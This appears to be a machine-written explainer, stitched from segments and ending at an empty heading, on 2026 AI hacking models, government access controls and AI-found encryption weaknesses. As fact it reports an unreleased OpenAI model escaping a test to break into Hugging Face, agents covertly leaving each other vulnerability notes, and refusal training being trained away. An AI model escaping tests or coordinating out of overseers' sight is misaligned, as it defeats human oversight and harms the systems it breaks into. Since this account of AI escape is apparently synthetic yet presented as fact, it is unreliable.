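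That changed in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained both to hack better and to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95 percent of the time, up from 57.3 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied 1.5 percent of the time, and 2 percent with its outer filters removed. For this kind of request, nearly all of the protection came from training the model to refuse, and further training could undo that protection.

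By November OpenAI was releasing its strongest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, much as Anthropic had released its own in April, with access limited at first to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown, serious flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux exploits work only for someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) stresses that all the figures come from OpenAI's own tests. Google now also gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

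OpenAI has been more eager than Anthropic to reach many defenders quickly. In April it offered its tools to anyone who could pass its checks, while about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Wider access helps small defenders, whom Glasswing's first round mostly missed, but it also gives impostors more chances to pass the checks.

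Vetting also gives the developers power over the security industry. A security company that gets the best model early can offer customers something its competitors cannot. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two developers as helping to decide which companies get that advantage.

### Keeping models from adversaries

Rules that predate Mythos barred Chinese and Russian companies from joining Glasswing. Anthropic already refused customers based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Chinese companies had been getting around this rule through foreign subsidiaries, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than half owned by companies from an excluded country, wherever it operates.

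Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* gives several reasons for banning Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude. Chinese law can force companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, their products may end up serving China's military, and they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The last reason is also commercial. But the ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), so the company probably believes its security argument, even if the ban also helps it compete or look patriotic.

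The ownership ban works best against companies that buy openly, such as Huawei and Lenovo. Hackers can get past it by lying about who they are. In the same month, Anthropic caught a suspected Chinese state group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The ban therefore stops Chinese software makers from using AI for defence more reliably than it stops Chinese spies from using it for attacks.

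### Government work

American developers have reasons to want the government's goodwill, since it buys their models and can obstruct their releases. Anthropic said in April that it was discussing Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive" abilities with American officials, and it later reportedly placed engineers at the NSA. OpenAI said that conversations with national security leaders had informed its access programme. In August Anthropic described working with the US government on who else should get access to Mythos.

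This is good evidence that officials influence who gets a model. There is much less evidence that they influence what the companies train, since the models in these announcements are general ones or products for security firms. Anthropic was also in a legal battle with the Pentagon when it announced Mythos, so it has not simply tried to please officials.

### Protecting models from theft

A model that only vetted customers can use is a target for theft, so developers also try to secure those customers' access. Anthropic requires Glasswing partners to meet security requirements before they get access, and since September OpenAI has required individual users in its programme to log in with a physical security key. Investigators looked into a report that someone had accessed Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted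 Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*.

These rules protect access to the model. A company can cut off that access once it notices a break-in, but it can't stop a thief from using stolen weights. A developer that fears theft therefore has a reason to keep the weights on its own servers and to let customers see as little as possible. Anthropic's August products also limit what customers see, and a customer who receives only finished patches has less material for training an imitation.

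### Why Chinese developers publish their models

Chinese companies can win users abroad by releasing open weights. A foreign customer may hesitate to send its source code to a server in China, but it can download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines, usually for less than an American model would cost. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* reports that in July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and that Hugging Face used a predecessor of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to strengthen its systems. The head of Vercel, an American web hosting company, expected GLM-5.3's low price to make it "a boon for defensive security work".

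Z.ai let security partners try GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else because of "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same abilities help attackers and defenders. Its reasoning was close to Anthropic's, but it gave defenders far less time than Anthropic did. Companies in Mosk's study took a median of 22 days to publish a flaw after registering it, even with Mythos Preview to help. At that pace, many flaws that Z.ai's partners found on the first day would still have been unpublished when everyone else got the model. With a longer delay, Z.ai would have lost the attention of the users it wanted.

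Much less is known about what the Chinese state expects of these developers. Its published rules deal with vulnerabilities. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba over Log4j, so a developer whose model finds thousands of flaws has good reason to report serious ones to it early. But if Beijing wanted to keep a hacking advantage to itself, it would have reason to stop companies from publishing such models, because American defenders can download them too. It let Z.ai and Moonshot publish theirs, which suggests that it values the spread of Chinese AI more than that advantage, or that it has not yet decided. It may also have had the models before the public did.

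### Would an adversary get there anyway?

Developers often defend building these models on the ground that somebody else soon will. Anthropic wrote in April that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- An adversary will soon have a comparable model, whatever the American developer does.
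- The adversary will use it for attacks whether or not an American model exists.
- Defenders who get the American model first can make those attacks less harmful.
- Building the American model does not create dangers as large as the ones it prevents.

If all four are true, a developer that stops gives up protection and prevents nothing.

The measured lag of four to seven months supports the word "soon". Shortly after Mythos Preview appeared, IAPS predicted that adversaries could match it by November 2026 or sooner, which was about right. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits in Anthropic's test, was available by about the end of August, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Anthropic had expected it to take longer, predicting in June that many other companies would need another 6 to 12 months.

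It is hard to establish that adversaries would gain the same abilities whatever the American developer does, because copying the leader would also produce a short lag. Suppose an American company finishes a model in April and a Chinese company matches it in November. If the Chinese company would have got there in November on its own, the American model gives defenders a seven-month head start. But if the Chinese company would have needed until the following April without learning from the American model, building that model also gave the adversary the ability five months early. Defenders then have to do enough in their seven months to make up for five extra months of attacks.

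The evidence suggests that distillation explains only part of China's progress. American officials think it explains most of it, but Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on the cyber ranges despite having little access to it. A leader can also help its followers just by showing what is possible, and 360 was comparing its own tool to Mythos within two months of Anthropic's announcement.

The argument is stronger as a defence of one company than of the whole American industry. Restraint by Anthropic alone would have delayed China very little, because OpenAI would have reached much the same point by May. But if all the leading American companies had held back, China would have had less to copy.

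Building the model can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and involved no adversary. According to Axios, two OpenAI employees said in August that the company's agents had set up a message board where they left notes about vulnerabilities, which helped the agents break in. An American developer has to weigh the risk of such accidents when deciding whether to keep building.

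Goldstein also objects that efforts to contain such models "will probably fail". He notes that Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its own code on March 31, a week before it announced Mythos Preview, and that leading companies typically copy one another's abilities within months. He does not claim that the leak included model weights, which anyone would need to run Mythos, but the leak shows that a company can lose closely held files by mistake. If an adversary stole the weights in the first week, it would have the model as early as most defenders did, and the case for building it first would fail.

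Even if no one steals the model, restricting its release gives defenders only about five to seven months. The case for restricting release anyway is that defenders can put those months to use, and some did. The companies with Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and people whose phones and browsers update automatically benefited almost immediately. Anthropic has also said it will put more of its support into fixing flaws and getting the fixes installed, the steps that take the most time.

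Five to seven months is a short time for operators of industrial systems to patch their software. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 such organisations in which only 15 percent installed patches at least once a month. In most sectors, operators patched every three months or less often, partly because they had to keep the equipment running. At that pace they can patch about twice in five to seven months, and the software maker needs part of that time to find the flaw and write the fix.

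Publishing a fix also alerts attackers. According to figures that IAPS reproduces, the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years for 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. The data include only flaws with exploits, which may explain part of the fall, since a flaw disclosed in April could be counted in the April figure only if attackers exploited it at once. But even an average many times longer than 20 hours would be shorter than three months.

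The Linux Foundation was among Glasswing's launch partners and Mozilla had used Mythos Preview, yet seven months later GPT-6 Cyber still found hundreds of unknown flaws in the Linux kernel and 81 serious ones in Firefox. These findings are a reason to give defenders each stronger model before an adversary has one. But developers can repeat that argument for every new model, and it doesn't establish when they should stop.

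## How does the rivalry change US government control over AI models?

During 2026 the US government began deciding, case by case, who could use the strongest American AI models and when. No statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so officials relied on procurement law, export law and requests that companies hesitated to refuse. Fear of losing to rivals led them both to loosen and to tighten control. In early June they shortened their planned review of new models after concerns that it would slow American companies. Ten days later they ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two best models.

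### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first clash was over autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, not China. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms let military customers use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

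In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to label the company a supply-chain risk, or to get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

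The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, which let it exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The appeals court upheld one designation, but in August a federal judge in San Francisco found the other unlawful because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The four-page written justification relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access models the military had already installed, which the government later backed away from.

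On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet by April it was using Mythos Preview. The San Francisco judge noted that officials were still discussing sensitive work with Mythos, and considered this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The two are not entirely inconsistent, since an agency can experiment with a model it would never build into its main systems. But the ability to find zero-days evidently mattered enough to officials that they used a model from a company they were trying to expel.

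### Thirty days instead of ninety

The White House at first controlled access to Mythos Preview informally. It rejected a plan to let about 70 more companies use the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Officials had security concerns and thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors.

They then drafted an executive order that would give the government access to new models up to 90 days before other users. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump said that day that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

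The order he signed on June 2 allows a wait of up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Competition was a publicly stated reason for revisiting the draft, but companies also had a commercial interest in a shorter wait.

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs government agencies and does not by itself bind companies. It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer would give the government temporary access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those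 partners together with officials.

Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed order rules this out by stating that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have used this order to require permits, because it invokes no statute that would allow it.

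If Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, a 90-day wait would use up about 40 to 75 percent of the period in which only Americans have a given ability, and a 30-day wait about 15 to 25 percent. But the wait would delay users more than researchers, who can train the next model while officials examine the last one. Software makers would also lose time they could spend finding flaws in their own products.

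### The export-control letter of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which has a filter against hacking requests. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

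An American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any such method. Anthropic thought that if this justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release a new one. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the danger for outsiders to compare with its account.

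Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow. It cited two provisions:

- A 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security
- A regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia

Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, whatever their country or purpose.

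It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Anthropic's customers send requests and get answers, but never receive the model's weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no source code or technology changed hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

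Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might answer. Access might amount to handing over the technology, because distillation can copy some of a model's abilities. But under existing export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is probably a better reason for Congress to change the law than for treating access as an export under existing law. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

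The action meant to keep Mythos 5 from foreign spies also affected the NSA. DiMolfetta reports that some analysts learned they would lose the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. The NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had reportedly received Mythos through Project Glasswing. The action therefore disrupted some of the work of finding weaknesses before foreign spies did.

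On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls. About 100 organisations reportedly regained access to Mythos 5 (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

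In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The controls lasted less than three weeks, but they led to an agreement that gave the government a continuing say over Anthropic's future models.

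### GPT-5.6 and the NSA's reviews

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the same day as Lutnick's partial exemption. At the government's request, it gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI did not want this to become the "long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE. The administration cleared a broad launch about twelve days later. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took the episode as evidence that officials were not simply singling out Anthropic.

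In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published in December, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and asked developers to pause some research on breaking encryption. He does not name the rejected models, say when this happened or explain whether the developers could have released them anyway.

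Two days later the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Part of the disagreement may be about who decides, since the NSA could test a model and leave the White House or Commerce to ask for a delay. There is good evidence that the NSA reviews models, because the June order gives it that task and its deputy director discussed it. Only VandeHei's report supports the claim that the government has rejected several models.

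VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the top models. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks. If it receives a model up to 30 days before other partners, it could search widely used software for zero-days before the software's makers can use the same model to do so. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model, but does not itself prohibit such searches. No public evidence shows that the NSA has delayed a model to protect its own operations. The conflict of interest still resembles the one in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, although other departments have a published vote in that process.

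### Lighter rules or tighter control?

Fear of China supports lighter rules because a developer that waits for approval earns less and gives its rivals time to catch up. RANE warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The same fear also supports tighter control, because Chinese and Russian intelligence can use any model that is available to everyone, and Chinese developers can train on its answers. American agencies accused six Chinese developers of doing so. On June 30 the CIA's director compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

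In May, officials accepted the argument for lighter rules and shortened the review, but in June the argument for control prevailed and they stopped two models that were already in use. Withdrawing a model is worse than delaying it, because customers already depend on it. Anthropic said it had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the launch, so officials could have raised their concerns earlier.

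The two models also posed different risks. Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia, and any it had failed to block could still use GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do what the demonstration had shown. Withholding Fable 5 for nineteen days therefore probably did little to hinder adversaries. By late August they could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

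The case for restricting Mythos 5 was stronger, since no open-weight model matched it on the British cyber ranges until Kimi K3.1 Pro did in the autumn. Controls can deny an adversary a capability only while it has no good substitute. That favours narrow limits on the strongest models for a few months, with defenders exempt from the start. The Commerce Department adopted roughly this arrangement for Mythos 5 on June 26, two weeks after cutting off everyone's access.

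### Is this a licensing system?

In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He notes that because the framework is secret, the public does not know which models it covers, who has access to it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

He makes the full argument in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). No single step created a licence, in his view, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The threat of another export-control letter gives companies a reason to agree. The administration replies that participation is voluntary, and can point to the order's explicit rejection of licensing. The actions differed in how much choice they left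 the developer:

| Action | Legal basis | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | None that binds companies | Yes |
| June 12 letter on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export control law | Only by challenging it in court |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A request | Yes, but it risked a similar letter |
| NSA review since August | An unpublished framework | Officially yes, on terms that are secret |

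Conner works for a progressive think tank and is openly hostile to Trump, but his conclusion does not depend on his politics. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

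His argument is weaker where he treats the June 12 letter as a warning to companies that do not comply with the government's requests. The framework did not exist yet, and Anthropic had already let officials test Fable 5, so the letter can hardly have been a punishment for refusing review. The administration may have been acting on an older dispute with the company, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests. In either case, cooperating with the government's tests did not protect Anthropic.

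The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 amounted to licensing in practice, though not in law. OpenAI showed officials the model and launched it broadly only once they agreed. The difference matters to developers because a licensing statute would normally set a standard, require reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. Under the present arrangement, officials can change the standard from one model to the next, or favour one company, without outsiders being able to tell. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

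The government has a good reason to keep its tests secret, because they could show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA most. That reason does not explain why it also keeps secret the rules on who may take part and how long a review can last.

### Allies who depend on American models

The June letter made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that Washington can now take it away within days. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened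 allies' cyber capabilities.

The harm in June was probably limited. American customers lost the models too, the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski also acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, which defenders can fix without a frontier model. The order in which access returned supports their argument better. The partners who regained Mythos 5 on June 26 were American organisations, while foreign defenders had to wait for Commerce to lift the controls altogether. In a months-long emergency, the same order could leave allies exposed while American companies repaired their systems.

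Most countries can't realistically train a comparable model at home. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year. At that rate, a country that could just afford a leading model today would need about 8 to 43 times as much money to afford one in three years.

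They instead recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models as a fallback, pool resources with their neighbours, train specialists and continue ordinary security work.

The open-weight fallback has become more useful since Woodward and Rogoyski described it using the example of Kimi K3, because Moonshot has released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw a copy that an ally has already downloaded, but the ally would still depend on Moonshot for the next version. The model is also less proven at finding and exploiting new flaws, and a defence ministry may hesitate to let a Chinese model examine its networks, even on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the fallback as both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

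Guarantees of access are harder to rely on, because Commerce claims the power to reimpose controls when circumstances change. Britain has come closest to secure access. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts said in April they could use Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute. In December, weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, the institute published tests of the model with its safeguards off, so the secret framework had evidently not ended that cooperation. But Britain offers something in return, since American developers and agencies use the institute's tests. An ally without comparable expertise has less to bargain with and more reason to install a Chinese model, which would give Chinese developers the foreign users that RANE feared American companies would lose.

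## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in encryption?

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had already told the US government, which on December 2 urged a faster switch to newer methods but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Neither the companies nor the government identified the weak methods. According to press reports, the administration also asked AI companies to pause this research, partly because it feared China would steal it. The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down, but has not said whether it asked for a pause.

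### The mathematics behind encryption

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key even though others on the network can read their messages. They use *public-key cryptography*, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest methods, multiplies two large prime numbers, and an attacker who sees only the product has to find the primes. Elliptic-curve cryptography adds a point on a curve to itself *k* times, and an attacker who sees the first and last points has to find *k*. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a computer check, for example, that an update came from Microsoft.

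Nobody has proved that these calculations are hard to reverse. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to reverse them have failed. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might find a mathematical way to do it.

A weakness can be serious without letting anyone read a message. For a common type of elliptic curve, the best publicly known method of finding *k* takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long shorter methods would take on an imaginary computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

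| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 2 weeks |

A discovery that reduced the work needed for an attack to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would pose no immediate threat, but a second discovery that made the attack a million times faster would.

Governments were already planning to replace these methods because a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break both RSA and elliptic curves. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the replacements as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such machines. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the point closest to a given position is very hard in a lattice that large.

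### HAWK and the lattice papers

Anthropic published two sets of results about post-quantum methods in 2026, both separate from the secret findings. In July, it reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a signature method that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had studied HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and finding it took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack put no users at risk.

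On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an internal Claude model. Three supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain problems on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns allow smaller keys. The method is quasi-polynomial, meaning the work grows much more slowly than in an exponential method but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, on a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a 302-digit number, while a quasi-polynomial method might take about 10³⁰, still far too many to be practical. These are not estimates for real keys.

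Anthropic showed the results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The panel concluded that the attack did not break the main US post-quantum standards, but expected the attack to improve. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, thinks the attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, adds that the research did not improve ordinary computers' attacks on the main lattice systems. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but her assessment agrees with the panel's.

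### The findings that remain secret

Anthropic (2026) published the most detailed official account of the secret findings on December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said their researchers had made the discoveries separately in "recent months." The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates, and did not say whether they had found the same weakness.

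On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office had already warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. The warning came two days after the lattice papers but may not have been about them. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) stresses that the lattice result concerned a new generation of encryption, not the methods that protect most of today's traffic.

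Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has confirmed the secret findings on the record. He told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). He also said it posed no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed his agency, so his confirmation may rest partly on American information.

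The public does not know which encryption methods are weak, but there are some clues. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), The New York Times named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern on December 7. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators to remove several methods used in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies, and suggested larger RSA keys as a temporary measure for systems that could not yet switch. That advice would make sense if some elliptic curves were weaker than large RSA keys. But the NSA did not say any methods were broken, and it had not approved them for national security systems anyway.

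VandeHei of Axios goes further than the official statements. He reports, without naming sources, that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If he is right, the remaining obstacle is partly the cost, which a large state could afford more easily than a criminal gang.

### Why no company can patch it

Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue by correcting its own code. But a mathematical weakness in an encryption method affects every product that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes. No single company can fix it, because computers that communicate have to use the same replacement. A bank that stops accepting the old method will lose customers whose devices cannot use the new one.

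Owners have to replace devices that store the old method in chips or in software that nobody can update. The NSA warns that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection now could mean expensive hardware replacements later. An executive order from June 2026 requires agencies to finish switching by 2035. The most important systems must use new methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. In October the US standards agency, NIST, finalised a similar plan to discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and ban them from federal systems after 2035 (Okeke, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained*).

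Anthropic and OpenAI, which know about the weaknesses, had planned to switch their own systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. This is good evidence that they take the problem seriously, since a rushed change costs money and can break things. Their schedule is weaker evidence of how quickly everyone else could switch, because the two companies have skilled engineers and relatively new systems.

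Even a fast switch cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read once they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a system takes *y* years to switch, and its last message under the old method must stay secret for another *x* years. If an adversary breaks the old method in fewer than *x* + *y* years, it can read some messages while they still matter. A foreign ministry that switches in 2030 and needs 20 years of secrecy is safe only if nobody breaks the old method before 2050.

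Signatures are easier to protect in this respect, because a forged signature is useful only while some device still accepts the old method. Switching every device to a new method in time prevents the harm completely.

Lattice-based encryption is still a better choice than RSA or elliptic curves, even though Anthropic said that its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The published attack needs a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists, and such a computer could break RSA and elliptic curves too. This holds only if users can replace the new methods again. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this ability to switch algorithms as the real measure of readiness.

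### Did the government ask for a pause?

Reports of a pause emerged between December 4 and 7. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, summarises several of them. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the NSA's response on December 8. The main claims have different levels of support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
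| The administration asked AI companies to pause work on breaking encryption | Unnamed sources, according to VandeHei |
| OpenAI stopped at the NSA's request | A report in The Information, cited by Alspach |
| Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google largely stopped in November | One source cited by Reuters, according to Alspach |
| Foreign spies are "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people | NSA statement, reported by The Straits Times |
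| The NSA is "not slowing down advances in technology" | The same NSA statement |

According to Grubbs, the Financial Times described the request more narrowly. It reported that the NSA wanted companies to pause their investigations and leave further work to small teams cooperating with the agency.

The NSA's denial is compatible with all these reports, because an agency can ask for a pause in one branch of mathematics and still say that it is not slowing technology as a whole. The NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

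Officials therefore probably asked for some kind of restraint. Several news organisations reported it, and the companies announced that they were adding safeguards to stop even their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. How far the companies complied is less clear. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Reuters confirmed that all three had paused, but the claim relies on one source for Anthropic and Google, so "confirmed" is too strong. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all three did. Anthropic also published its lattice papers in November, although its research had supposedly been on hold since October. It may have finished the work earlier, or the hold may have applied only to encryption already in use.

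VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. That fear is reasonable, since a new mathematical method might fit in a short document, whereas the weights of a large model fill terabytes. An employee could also explain the main idea in a conversation, and changing passwords after such a theft would not help.

### Anthropic blocks its customers

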